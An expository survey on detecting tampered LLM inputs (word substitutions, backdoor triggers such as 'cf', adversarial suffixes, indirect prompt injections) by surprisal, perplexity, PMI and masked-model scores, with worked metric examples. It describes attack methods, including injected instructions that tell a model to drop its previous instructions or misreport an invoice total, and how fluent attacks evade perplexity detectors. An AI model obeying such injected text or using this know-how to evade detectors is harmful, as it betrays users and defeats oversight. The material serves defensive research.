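# Detecting substituted or injected tokens in model inputs by how well they fit their context

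## What is being looked for, and what makes a word implausible

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and computes what text is likely to follow. Its input, called the prompt, often has more than one author. A company writes standing instructions, a user types a question, and software adds relevant web pages, emails or documents. Anyone who can write any part of the prompt can try to change what the model does.

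One family of detectors looks for tampering by measuring how well words fit their context. An attacker who swaps a word, inserts a code word or appends a machine-generated string often leaves text that an ordinary writer would not produce, and a language model can measure how unlikely that text is. This approach is appealing largely because it needs no list of known attacks. But it measures only how unlikely the text is, so what it can detect depends on what the attacker had to change.

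### Five targets

*UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates several attacks on one input, a request to judge the sentiment of a film review. The review compares the film to "a times portrait of grief that keeps shifting focus to the journalist".

The smallest change is a substitution, in which the attacker replaces one word of a legitimate input with another. In the review, an attacker might change "grief" to "dolour", hoping that a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative will misclassify it. This usually changes one to four tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes). Context can reveal the swap if the new word is less usual in that place than the old one, and there is some reason to expect this. The detection method in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) is based on the observation that attackers'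 substitutes differ consistently in frequency from the words they replace. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) compares four automated attacks with substitutions written by people. In all five cases, the substitutes were rarer than the original words, and the gap was smallest for the substitutions people wrote. However, frequency is only a proxy for fit, because a word that is rare everywhere, such as "dolour", can still fit its context, as it would in a sonnet.

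A trigger is a word or phrase that activates behaviour an attacker planted in the model during training. Lin and colleagues insert the trigger "cf" into the review, so that it reads "keeps cf shifting focus". This adds one or two tokens and leaves every original word in place. It is about the easiest case for a context score, because "cf" almost never appears in that position in English. But an attacker can also choose an ordinary phrase as the trigger. Lin and colleagues point out that many techniques for planting such behaviour in LLMs leave the text fluent. The context then provides far less evidence of a trigger.

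An adversarial suffix is text, found by an automated search, that an attacker appends to a request, typically one the model would otherwise refuse. The search tries tokens and keeps those that make the forbidden answer more likely. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, describe such a message as a base prompt followed by an unbroken run of tokens. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, give an example of about a dozen words, some of them run together, among stray brackets and asterisks. So a suffix of this sort has perhaps twenty or thirty tokens, and nearly every one is a poor continuation of the one before. Some newer search methods also reward readable text, which makes their suffixes much less conspicuous.

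An attacker can also plant an instruction in a web page, email or file that the software later fetches. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on LLMs, uses this point of entry to distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the attacker prompts the model directly to get around its safety training. The same search program can generate text for either attack, so the name of an attack method does not show which one a detector has to find.

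Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected 15,387 injected instructions from public web pages and server responses. The common ones are short. One template uses five words plus a fixed phrase to tell the model to drop its previous instructions and say the phrase. Another uses 37 words to declare its page the authoritative source on some topic. Such instructions add roughly ten to fifty tokens, all of which may be good English, but the switch from a recipe or a job advertisement to a command for a machine can stand out.

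Whether anything is wrong with the command may depend on facts outside the text. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is content to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the software to carry out the document's instructions. Khodayari and colleagues met a similar problem when they searched for known attack phrases. They found 31,206 matches, but on inspection only about half were working instructions. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases.

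How well an injected instruction fits its context also depends on its subject. Chang and colleagues contrast two instructions hidden in an invoice that a user wants summarised. One is to advertise an unrelated product, which a score that compares topics could help detect. The other is to report a lower total than the invoice shows, such as $50 instead of $500, and it uses only vocabulary that belongs in an invoice.

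A request rewritten in natural prose has no altered span, because the attacker writes the whole message. The attacker might write a scene from a novel in which a character explains the forbidden thing, or split the goal across several harmless-looking turns of a conversation. Pratap and colleagues call such a prompt semantic if its perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is) is in the range of ordinary text and it contains no compact run of tokens whose removal would disarm it. Lin and colleagues base their detector on the opposite premise, that the attack fails if any word of the inserted text is missing. A context score is meant to find a part that does not fit the rest, and a message written fluently throughout has no such part.

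### Tokens, surprisal, perplexity and entropy

Before a model can score text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. Under byte-pair encoding, a standard method, a string gets its own token only if it appears often enough in the tokeniser's training text (*Broken-Token*, 2025). "Film" would normally be one token. "Fi1m", with a digit in place of the letter "l", would probably be split into two or three. It is one of the misspellings Lin and colleagues use to illustrate an attack by small perturbations. A detector that scores words therefore has to combine the scores of their tokens.

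At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surprisal of the token that actually appears is the negative logarithm of its probability. If three consecutive tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.001, their surprisals are about 0.7, 1.4 and 6.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, their surprisals add, so a word's surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

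Perplexity turns the surprisals of a whole text into one number. For n tokens with surprisals s₁ to sₙ,

perplexity = exp((s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n).

In the example, the average surprisal is 3.0 nats and the perplexity is 20, which is equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. Adding seven more tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, lowers the average to 1.4 nats and the perplexity to about 4, although the token with probability 0.001 is still there. A long, ordinary prompt can hide a short, strange insertion in this way, so many detectors use windowed perplexity, which means computing perplexity over short stretches and taking the highest value as the score.

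All of these values depend on the scoring model, so a different model would give different values for the same text. The scoring model may be the model being protected or a smaller one.

Entropy describes how spread out the prediction is before the next token arrives:

entropy = −Σ p ln p, summed over every token in the vocabulary.

Entropy is the average surprisal of the next token under the model's predicted probabilities. If four continuations are equally likely and nothing else is possible, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. If one continuation has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17 nats, but if one of the 0.01 tokens appears, its surprisal is 4.6 nats. A detector that tracks entropy therefore responds to stretches where many continuations are plausible, while one that tracks surprisal responds to unlikely tokens.

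### Measures of a detector

A score becomes a detector when someone sets a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. In a test with 1,000 legitimate inputs and 100 attacks, the detector might flag 50 of the legitimate inputs and 80 of the attacks.

The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that the detector flags, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of attacks that it flags, 0.80. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 80 out of 130, or 0.62. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

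F1 = 2 × 0.62 × 0.80 / (0.62 + 0.80) ≈ 0.70.

F1 depends heavily on the mix of attacks and legitimate inputs. With 10,000 legitimate inputs and the same 5% false-alarm rate, the same detector raises 500 false alarms, which lowers its precision to 0.14 and its F1 to 0.24. On a test that is half attacks, a program that flags every input gets an F1 of 0.67. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also note that F1 ignores true negatives, the legitimate inputs that pass without a flag, which make up most of the traffic in a working system.

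AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random legitimate input, with 0.5 as chance. If three attacks score 9, 6 and 3 and three legitimate inputs score 5, 4 and 2, the attack scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A high AUROC shows that a score ranks inputs well overall, but there may still be no threshold that catches enough attacks at a false positive rate users would tolerate.

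### Three kinds of context

A context score can compare a word with the other words nearby, with the words before it, or with the words on both sides. The difference shows in the sentence "The waiter brought the bill and she ate it with a spoon", where an attacker has replaced "soup" with "bill".

A word can be compared with the other words nearby, usually by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. "Bill" often occurs near "waiter" and seldom near "spoon", so the evidence is mixed when both are nearby. Such comparisons usually ignore word order, in which case "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same score.

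LLMs that generate text predict each token from the ones before it. If an attacker inserts "bill" after "The waiter brought the", its surprisal is low because it is among the most likely continuations. The surprisal rises later in the sentence, at "ate", which the attacker didn't change. A detector that uses surprisal can therefore notice that something is wrong but flag the wrong word. The model already computes the probabilities when it processes the prompt, which is why Alshaalan and Rodrigues can describe the extra work as negligible.

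To use the words on both sides, a detector can use a masked language model, which learns by filling in blanks. The detector hides "bill" and the model predicts the missing word from all the text around it. "Soup" and other foods now get most of the probability and "bill" gets very little, so "bill" itself has the high surprisal. The model has to make a separate prediction for each word tested. This method is less useful deep inside a long injected paragraph, because the attacker also wrote the surrounding words, so each word looks normal in its context.

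The user's intent decided the case of the completed report, but none of these comparisons takes it into account unless the builder deliberately includes the user's request in the context.

### The assumption and its exceptions

Every method of this kind assumes that altered text is less probable than what honest users of the same system write, though it need not be improbable in absolute terms. Alshaalan and Rodrigues say that perplexity detectors rely on adversarial suffixes being statistically unlikely and visibly disfluent. Pratap and colleagues restate the assumption as a testable condition, that attacks fall in the high-perplexity tail.

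Surprisal can miss substituted words and can also flag legitimate ones. If a pet owner writes that the vet has put the dog on meloxicam, the painkiller's name will have high surprisal because few sentences contain it and a model will spread its probability over many other words. Newly coined words can also have high surprisal. *Humpty Dumpty* (2020), a study of attacks that plant text in the collections from which models learn word meanings, points out that the sudden appearance of unknown words on Twitter is not anomalous in itself. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics as content with naturally high perplexity, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues add multilingual and noisy prompts.

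For the opposite failure a common word is enough. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the perplexity of three short sentences under GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1044.97 |

An attacker who changes "good" to "bad" reverses the review but multiplies its perplexity by less than two, while a typing error multiplies it by more than seven. Any cut-off that flags the reversal will therefore flag the typing error too. The absolute value of the score also means little, since four plain words score 137, probably because such a short text gives the model very little to predict from.

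### The order of work

How often the assumption fails depends on the attack and the traffic, so a builder first decides what to detect. A score that picks out one odd word may not work for a planted paragraph. The builder then chooses among co-occurrence counts, the surprisal of single words, and perplexity over a window or a whole prompt. A detector that does more than reject the input, for example by cutting out the inserted text and passing on the rest, must also find where the altered span begins and ends.

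Then the builder sets the threshold, which determines how many legitimate inputs the detector will flag. The choice depends on what happens after an alarm, because blocking a message outright harms an innocent user more than sending it to a second, slower check. Finally, the builder tests the detector against fluent attacks, whose text a language model scores as ordinary language. Without this step, the detector has been tested only against attackers who made no effort to word their text naturally.

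## Scoring words by co-occurrence: the method from speech recognition

A speech recognition program normally outputs only words from its own vocabulary, so its mistakes are correctly spelled words in the wrong place, and a spelling checker misses them. In the early 2000s, several researchers looked for these mistakes by searching transcripts for words that had little to do with the words around them. *Semantic Similarity for Detecting Recognition Errors in Automatic Speech Transcripts* (Inkpen and Désilets, 2005) describes a version that needs only a count of how often words appear together in a large collection of text (a corpus).

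A substituted word in a prompt poses a similar problem, since one real word appears where another belongs. The method is also the simplest way to score a word's fit with its context by hand, and several of its difficulties recur with language models.

### Pointwise mutual information

If a corpus has N words and a word w appears C(w) times, the probability of w is C(w)/N. Two unrelated words would appear together with a probability equal to the product of their separate probabilities. PMI is the logarithm of the observed probability divided by that product:

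PMI(w₁, w₂) = log [P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) · P(w₂))] = log [C(w₁, w₂) · N / (C(w₁) · C(w₂))].

Suppose a corpus of one million words contains "plasma" 100 times and "screen" 1,000 times (the counts are invented). By chance, the two would appear together 0.1 times. If they appear together 20 times, the ratio of actual to expected co-occurrences is 200, and the PMI is ln 200, or 5.3. If "Holland" appears 500 times and appears with "screen" once, against 0.5 times expected by chance, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is 0.7. A PMI of zero means the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means they appear together less often.

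PMI is the surprisal of w₁ on its own minus its surprisal given w₂, because dividing P(w₁, w₂) by P(w₂) gives the probability of w₁ when w₂ is nearby. It therefore measures how much the neighbour helps to predict the word, whatever the word's general frequency. For example, the painkiller meloxicam might have a probability of one in ten million in English at large and one in ten thousand near the word "vet". Its surprisal is high in both cases, at 16.1 and 9.2 nats, but its PMI with "vet" is 6.9 nats, which indicates that it fits the context.

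Before settling on PMI, Inkpen and Désilets compared five measures of relatedness with human ratings of noun pairs. On two standard lists of 30 and 65 pairs, PMI correlated with the ratings at 0.76 and 0.75. Two measures that compare the words' co-occurrence profiles correlated at only 0.41 to 0.52. Inkpen and Désilets think this is probably because those measures used a corpus of 100 million words, while PMI used counts from a terabyte of web text. Two measures built on hand-made dictionaries correlated at 0.82 to 0.88, although the lists favoured them by including only nouns from *Roget's Thesaurus*. On real transcripts, PMI performed better than the thesaurus measure, most clearly where the recogniser had made many errors.

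PMI is unreliable when the counts are small. *A Study on Reliability Improvement of Speech Recognizer's Outputs* (Asami, 2019) describes two ways this happens. If two words never appear together, their PMI is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. If two rare words appear only once each, in the same text segment, their PMI is very high. In a collection of 100,000 segments, it would be ln 100,000, or 11.5. Two words that appear in the same 50 segments and nowhere else would get only 7.6, though the evidence that they are related is much stronger.

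Asami first gives every unseen pair a small fractional count. The next step tests whether the observed count is far enough from the count that chance predicts:

t = |observed − expected| / √observed.

The method sets the PMI to zero if t is at or below a threshold. For the two pairs above, t is about 1 and about 7, respectively, so a threshold between those values sets the first PMI to zero and keeps the second.

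The same correction would affect a search for tampering. A very rare trigger word has almost no recorded co-occurrences, so its corrected PMI with most of the prompt would be zero, which isn't evidence either way. A count of zero is more informative when both words are common. If each appears in 5,000 of the 100,000 segments, chance predicts 250 co-occurrences, so finding none is strong evidence that the words don't belong together.

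### From pair scores to a flagged word

The detector of Inkpen and Désilets works as follows.

1. Drop the stopwords, such as articles and prepositions. Their list has 779, which appear alongside almost everything and so reveal little about fit.
2. Take a neighbourhood of the word under test, either the ten content words on each side or the whole transcript.
3. Compute the PMI of every pair of words in the neighbourhood, then add a constant to all the scores so that the lowest is zero.
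4. Combine each word's pair scores into one coherence score. This can be their average, the highest of them or the average of the top three.
5. Average the coherence scores of the whole neighbourhood, and flag the word if its own score is below K times that average.

One of their examples comes from a meeting about whether to buy one large plasma screen or several cheaper ones. A speaker proposed to "tile them together", which the recogniser transcribed as "and Holland together". The table shows the method applied to five content words from this transcript, with invented scores.

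| | plasma | screen | expensive | cheaper | Holland | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plasma | – | 17 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| screen | 17 | – | 6 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| expensive | 5 | 6 | – | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| cheaper | 6 | 8 | 6 | – | 4 | 6 |
| Holland | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | – | 2 |

The average of the last column is 5.6. With K = 0.5, the cut-off is 2.8 and the detector flags only "Holland". With K = 1, the cut-off is 5.6 and the detector also flags "expensive", which the recogniser got right. On the real transcript, Inkpen and Désilets's filter removed "Holland" and three other wrong words ("Weenie", "local" and "aura") and kept every correct content word. This transcript is a favourable example, as their results on news broadcasts show.

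A suitable value of K depends on the lowest pair in the neighbourhood, because that pair determines the constant added in step 3. If another pair had a PMI ten points below the current lowest, every score in the table would rise by ten. "Holland" would then score 12 against an average of 15.6 (ignoring the low pair's own effect), and K = 0.5 would flag nothing. One strange pair can therefore make the detector less likely to flag the other words. At K = 1 the detector flags every word with below-average coherence, which in most texts will be about half of the words, whether or not anything is wrong.

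The rule for combining a word's pair scores also affects which words are flagged. Averaging all the scores penalises a correct word that belongs to a second topic in the same document, since it has little to do with most of the other words. Taking the highest score avoids this, but one accidental relation can then give a wrong word a high score. "Holland", for example, might score highly with "cheaper" because of web pages about cheap flights. A third rule uses the top three scores. In the tests, averaging all the scores was slightly better when the filter kept most words, and the other two rules were slightly better when it kept few. Inkpen and Désilets chose the top-three rule with a window of ten words on each side.

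### How well it found recognition errors

Inkpen and Désilets tested the filter on two programs' transcripts of 100 news stories. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words in the correct one, was 27.6% for a recogniser tuned to broadcast news and 62.3% for a dictation program poorly suited to the recordings. On the first set of transcripts, setting K = 1 halved the error rate among content words but lost 45% of the correct content words. On the second set, K = 1.2 halved the rate but lost 50%. Inkpen and Désilets concede that these losses are too high, though they believe someone skimming a recording is better off with gaps than with wrong words.

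Losing 45% of the correct words is a per-word false positive rate of 45%. The share of wrong words the filter caught depends on how the error rate is defined. Inkpen and Désilets computed it with a standard scoring program, which normally divides the number of errors by the length of the correct transcript. If it did so here, halving the rate means removing half of the wrong words. Deleting half of all the content words at random would do the same and lose 50% of the correct ones, so the filter did slightly better than chance on the good transcripts and no better on the poor ones. If the rate is instead the share of wrong words among those that remain, the filter did much better: starting from 20% wrong words, it would have removed about three quarters of them.

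Precision here is the share of kept words that are correct, and recall is the share of correct words that the filter keeps, whereas a security detector's precision and recall count the attacks it flags. Inkpen and Désilets report 100% recall at 80% precision. A filter that removes nothing always has 100% recall, and its precision is the share of content words that the recogniser got right. So if 20% of the content words were wrong before filtering, a filter that removed nothing would get the same result. They show the unfiltered error rate for content words only on a graph, but 20% is plausible, because the overall error rate of 27.6% also includes missing words and stopwords, and recognisers tend to make more mistakes on stopwords.

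This also changes a comparison they draw with an earlier system by Stephen Cox and Srinandan Dasmahapatra, which kept only 50% of the correct words at 80% precision. *High-Level Approaches to Confidence Estimation in Speech Recognition* (Cox and Dasmahapatra, 2002) reports that, on the speech corpus the earlier system used, 31% of the words the recogniser produced were wrong. Precision without filtering would therefore have been 69%, so the system had to discard words to reach 80%. Much of the gap between the two systems at 80% precision may come from their recognisers.

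Both systems had to filter words to reach 90% precision, where recall was 20% for PMI and 12% for the earlier system. PMI therefore separates right words from wrong ones to some extent. But if 80 of 100 content words are correct, 20% recall keeps 16 correct words and about two wrong ones, so the filter flags 82 words to catch 18 errors. The 20% recall also supports the less favourable reading of the halved error rate, because the other reading would mean about 90% precision with 55% of the correct words kept.

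The same idea had worked better in 2004, when Inkpen and Désilets's *Extracting Semantically-Coherent Keyphrases from Speech* applied it only to the few keywords that a summarising program extracts from each transcript. In a story about a Russian river city, the recogniser had turned "stands out" into "stanza" and part of "annihilated" into "elated". Both wrong words became keywords, and the filter removed both without losing a correct one. Over all the stories from the better recogniser, the share of wrong keywords fell from 10.6% to 5.4%, but the filter also removed 14.5% of the correct keywords. For the poorer recogniser, the share fell from 43.3% to 27.6%, and only 4.3% of the correct keywords were lost. The method probably worked better on keywords because the summarising program had already picked words central to the story, so the correct ones were strongly related to each other. Running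 text contains many correct words that have no particular connection to its topic.

### Latent semantic analysis and recogniser confidence

Cox and Dasmahapatra used latent semantic analysis in place of PMI. They built a table of 19,685 words by 19,396 newspaper stories, with entries based on how often each word appeared in each story. They then used matrix factorisation to reduce each word's row to a vector of 100 numbers. Words that appear in similar sets of stories get similar vectors, even if they never appear in the same story. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and a word's score is its average similarity to the other words in the sentence.

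The motivating example was a sentence about an oil company, in which the recogniser transcribed "its oil and gas production" as "its violin gas production". To find out how common such errors were, Cox and Dasmahapatra read about 600 recognised sentences without seeing the correct versions and marked the words that seemed clearly out of place. They marked 470 words, of which 421 (90%) were errors. They concluded that a reader using meaning alone could find only a small share of the errors, but with fairly high precision. The errors they caught were all uncommon nouns and verbs.

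Low automatic scores were about as common among correct words as among wrong ones, while high scores were much more common among correct words. The method was therefore better at confirming words than at catching errors. High scores went mostly to numbers and financial terms, which often appear together in business news. Low scores went to errors such as "violin", but also to ordinary, correctly recognised words that had not appeared with their neighbours in the training stories. "Gas" appears 1,946 times in those stories, yet its average similarity to the rest of the vocabulary is only 0.02, because it appears with a narrow set of words. "Proving" appears only 91 times but has an average of 0.385. The range of words a word appears with is thus a different property from its frequency, and a detector that ignores this will tend to flag any specialised word outside its usual subject.

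Someone looking for tampering needs evidence that a word is false, and low coherence provides little, although high coherence is some evidence that a word is genuine.

The score was more useful when combined with evidence from the recogniser. A recogniser can output its 100 best guesses for a sentence, and a word that appears in the same place in most of them is more likely to be right. Only about 85.5% of the words that appeared in all 100 guesses were correct, which limited the precision of this confidence measure. When Cox and Dasmahapatra multiplied the two scores, they could pick out a small set of words with higher precision than the guesses alone allowed, because the two kinds of evidence were largely independent.

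Later detectors also combined relatedness scores with other evidence. Shi (2008), in *An Investigation of Linguistic Information for Speech Recognition Error Detection*, added measures of relatedness to a detector that already used grammar and non-linguistic features, and got small but consistent improvements. Asami averaged the PMI of all word pairs in a sliding window and combined the result with the recogniser's confidence to judge whole recordings. On 782 Japanese phone calls, the combined score had a correlation of 0.72 with the true recognition rate. Judging a whole call is easier than judging one word because chance highs and lows in the scores cancel out.

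Errattahi, El Hannani and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Speech Recognition Errors Detection Using Supervised Learning Techniques*, trained three classifiers on television transcripts. They began with the recogniser's confidence in the word and its two neighbours, then added the probabilities of adjacent word pairs and a measure of how much the sentence's probability rises when the word is removed. With confidence alone, their neural network labelled every word as correct. It still scored 79.1% precision and 100% recall on correct words, because 79.1% of the words were correct. Its failure to flag any errors is clear because the paper also reports results for the error class, whereas in the 2005 figures such a failure is only likely. With all the features, the network found 11.7% of the errors, and 58.8% of its flags were right. A Bayesian classifier found 49.5%, with 40.2% of its flags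 right.

### Words that people substitute on purpose

There seems to be no published test of PMI on substituted words in prompts to LLMs. The closest work, *Detecting word substitutions* (Skillicorn, Roussinov and Fong, 2007), concerns intercepted messages. Its example is a terrorist who writes "The flower is in position" to avoid the word "bomb." Such a writer wants to hide a meaning from software that checks for suspicious words, whereas a substitution in a prompt is meant to change what software does. But in both cases, the detector has to find an ordinary word that does not fit.

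Fong, Roussinov and Skillicorn (2008), in *Detecting Word Substitutions in Text*, took 1,714 sentences from the emails of the energy company Enron and 566 from the Brown corpus, a 1961 collection of more formal writing. In a copy of each sentence, they replaced the first noun with the noun next to it on a list ranked by frequency. For example, "my lunch contained white tuna" became "my package contained white tuna". Choosing a noun of similar frequency removes a clue, since attackers' substitutes are usually rarer than the words they replace.

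Their form of PMI compares a word with the phrase next to it, so unlike the speech version it depends on word order. They took counts from the Yahoo search engine, lengthened the phrase until the search found nothing, and used the most unusual result. Their running example replaces "attack" with "campaign" in "we expect that the attack will happen tonight". Yahoo found "attack will happen" on 9,260 pages and "campaign will happen" on 132, and the misfit score rises from 363 to 24,417. The words on the left don't reveal the substitution, since "expect that the campaign" was more common than "expect that the attack", with 77 pages against 50.

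This score was weak on its own, detecting 54% of the substitutions in the Enron sentences at a false positive rate of 23%. Its AUROC was 0.71 on the Enron sentences and 0.70 on the Brown sentences. Fong and colleagues then trained a decision tree on nine measures. One was sentence oddity, which is the number of pages containing all the sentence's words except the word being tested, divided by the number containing all its words. For the running example it is 2.4 with "attack" and 3.5 with "campaign". The decision tree detected 94% of the Enron substitutions at a false positive rate of 11%, and 91% of the Brown substitutions at 15%. The measures were weak individually but worked well together because they failed on different sentences.

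These figures probably overstate how well the method would work against an attacker. The substitute was whatever noun came next on the list, so its meaning was effectively random. Some swaps also broke the grammar, as in "an vote will assist you" and "a object was released". Any writer would have corrected these errors, and they are easy to detect from phrase counts. The substitute also always replaced the first noun, whereas a detector that had to check every noun in a sentence would have several chances to raise a false alarm.

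Fong and colleagues inspected 100 sentences by hand and found three sources of error, all about equally common. Some original sentences were already ungrammatical or too short. In others, the substitute was the only informative word, so there was nothing to compare it with. In the rest, the substitute happened to fit the context. The last two would matter for prompts, because many questions are only a few words long and an attacker can look for a substitute that fits.

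Speed is a smaller obstacle. A full test of one measure took many hours, most of them spent querying the search engine, but a detector with its own table of counts would avoid that delay.

### Co-occurrence applied to whole prompts

*CoCoTen* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2025) uses word co-occurrence in prompts to detect jailbreaks. For each prompt, it builds a matrix with one row and one column for every word in the whole collection of prompts. Each cell records how often two words appear close together in that prompt, within a window of five words in the main experiments. Stacking the matrices for M prompts and a vocabulary of N words gives an N × N × M tensor, or three-dimensional array. Most of its cells are zero because each prompt uses only a small part of the vocabulary.

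The next step is to approximate the tensor as a sum of a few simple patterns. If X(i, j, k) is the count for words i and j in prompt k, then

X(i, j, k) ≈ Σ a(i, r) · b(j, r) · c(k, r), summed over the patterns r = 1 to R.

The values of a and b for one pattern describe a group of words that tend to appear near each other, such as "ignore", "previous" and "instructions". The value c(k, r) measures how strongly that pattern appears in prompt k. Kadali and Papalexakis mainly use ten patterns, so each prompt becomes a list of ten numbers. A nearest-neighbour classifier then labels each unlabelled prompt to match the labelled prompts with the most similar numbers.

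They tested it on four sets of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The baselines were BERT, a masked language model, and two standard classifiers that used weighted word frequencies: a support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest. The table gives F1 with 0.5% and 20% of the prompts labelled.

| Prompts | CoCoTen, 0.5% | SVM, 0.5% | Random forest, 0.5% | CoCoTen, 20% | SVM, 20% | Random forest, 20% | BERT |
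|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Classification | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Jailbreak LLMs | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Mixture of the first two | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

CoCoTen has a large advantage over the baselines when there are few labels, but some of the baselines may have learned nothing. If the two classes are the same size, a classifier that gives every prompt the same answer has an F1 of 0.67 on the class it always names and zero on the other, so its macro-averaged F1, the mean of the two, is 0.33. If Kadali and Papalexakis averaged F1 this way, the baselines that scored near 0.33 were giving every prompt the same answer. This is understandable, as 0.5% of the smallest collection is six or seven prompts. In that case, the comparison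 shows that CoCoTen can learn something from a handful of examples, which is useful when a new type of attack appears. Its performance is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.19 around a mean of 0.65 on the Jailbreak LLMs collection.

With 20% of the labels the advantage disappears, and on two collections the simple classifiers lead by 0.06 to 0.10. Kadali and Papalexakis attribute the weak results there to duplicates in one collection and machine-written prompts in the other, and they note that BERT also did poorly. But the SVM and the random forest reached 0.79 on both collections with plain word frequencies, above CoCoTen and BERT, so the data can't be the whole explanation. CoCoTen is much faster than BERT, taking 18 seconds on the first collection compared with BERT's 1,215.

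CoCoTen also differs from the speech filter in measuring whether a prompt's word combinations resemble those of known jailbreaks. It uses raw counts without comparing them with chance, so it does not measure whether a word fits its context. The prompts it ranked as most adversarial included requests to play an AI with no restrictions, a genre with a recognisable vocabulary. It labels the whole prompt, which would not help a builder find and remove one altered word. The factorisation covers all the prompts at once, labelled and unlabelled, so a new prompt has no list of numbers until the system factorises the tensor again or estimates the prompt's place in the existing patterns.

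Kadali and Papalexakis intend the method to work against new attack strategies, but all their prompts came from existing collections. No attacker had reworded a prompt to evade the method.

### Recognition errors compared with attacks

A speech recogniser confuses words that sound alike. It replaced "oil and" with "violin" in a sentence about gas production, and such a replacement fits its context only by chance. These errors also don't depend on whether a detector is running, whereas an attacker can take the detector into account when choosing a word. Fong and colleagues mention that al Qaeda for a time used "wedding" for "attack". Both are events at a set place and time that people have to travel to and coordinate, so most of the sentence suits either word. Anyone with access to a large corpus can compute PMI for candidate words and keep those that score well.

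Even an attacker who ignores the detector often has a reason to choose a word that fits. Making a program misread a film review without changing how people read it requires a near-synonym, and near-synonyms tend to appear alongside the same words. "Dolour" is rarer than "grief", but both occur with "loss" and "mourning". The new word's rarity is usually the only clue to such a substitution, and PMI discards part of that clue by correcting for how common each word is overall. Detectors that drop stopwords before scoring also miss any inserted word that is on the stopword list, which commonly includes "not", even though inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

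The words of an injected instruction support each other, which isolated recognition errors rarely do. Suppose a document has 90 content words and an attacker adds an instruction with ten more. With invented scores, each pair of document words scores 5, each pair of instruction words 7 and each mixed pair 2. If the detector averages each word's scores with all the other words, an instruction word has a coherence of 2.5 and a document word 4.7, so K = 0.6 flags only the ten injected words. Under the top-three rule that Inkpen and Désilets chose for transcripts, the instruction words score 7 and the document words 5, so the injected text looks like the most coherent part of the document. A setting that suits transcripts may therefore be wrong for injections.

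The share of bad words also differs. When a recogniser gets a fifth of the content words wrong, a filter has many errors to find. If one word in 1,000 in a stream of prompts is a substitute, a filter that flags 45% of legitimate words would raise about 450 false alarms for each substitute, even if it caught every substitute.

Speech recognisers favour word sequences that are common over short distances, so their errors often look acceptable beside the next word and seem odd only in the sentence as a whole. Cox and Dasmahapatra gave this as a reason for comparing words across the whole utterance. The same reasoning may apply to an injected sentence in good English on an unrelated subject. A co-occurrence score over a long stretch of text might detect the change of subject where a check of adjacent words would not, but nobody appears to have tested this on prompts.

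The speech detectors improved most when they combined a weak score for meaning with the recogniser's confidence, which drew partly on the sound. A typed prompt has no audio, so any improvement has to come from a better estimate of which words the context makes likely, which a language model can supply.

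## Scoring single words with a language model

Co-occurrence counts ignore word order and grammar. A language model uses both, so it can give "ate the bill" a low probability even though meals and bills often appear together. The three common ways to turn a model's probabilities into a score for one word differ in how much computation they need and in the kind of tampering they suit.

### Three scores for one word

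The score that takes the least compute is a word's surprisal given the words before it, because one pass of the model over the text gives the surprisal of every word. This works well for an inserted word that is odd as soon as it appears, such as the trigger "cf" in "keeps cf shifting focus", but less well for a substitute that fits the words before it, such as "bill" after "The waiter brought the".

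A second score is the fall in perplexity when the detector deletes the word. If an attacker inserted the word, deleting it restores the original text, and the perplexity should return to normal. The score also reflects the words that follow, because perplexity covers the whole sentence. But it works poorly for substitutions. Deleting "bill" leaves "The waiter brought the and she ate it with a spoon", which is ungrammatical, so the perplexity may rise and "bill" may seem to belong in the sentence.

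For the third score, the detector hides the word and a masked language model computes its probability from the context on both sides. This compares the word with others that could fill the same position, which is the right comparison for a substitution. If a word has several tokens, the detector should hide them all at once. Otherwise, if the tokeniser splits "dolour" into "dol" and "our", the visible "dol" makes "our" almost certain.

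| Score | Context used | Model passes for n words | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | Words before | 1 | Insertions that are odd at once |
| Fall in perplexity on deletion | Whole sentence | n + 1 | Single insertions |
| Masked probability | Words on both sides | n | Substitutions, and also insertions |

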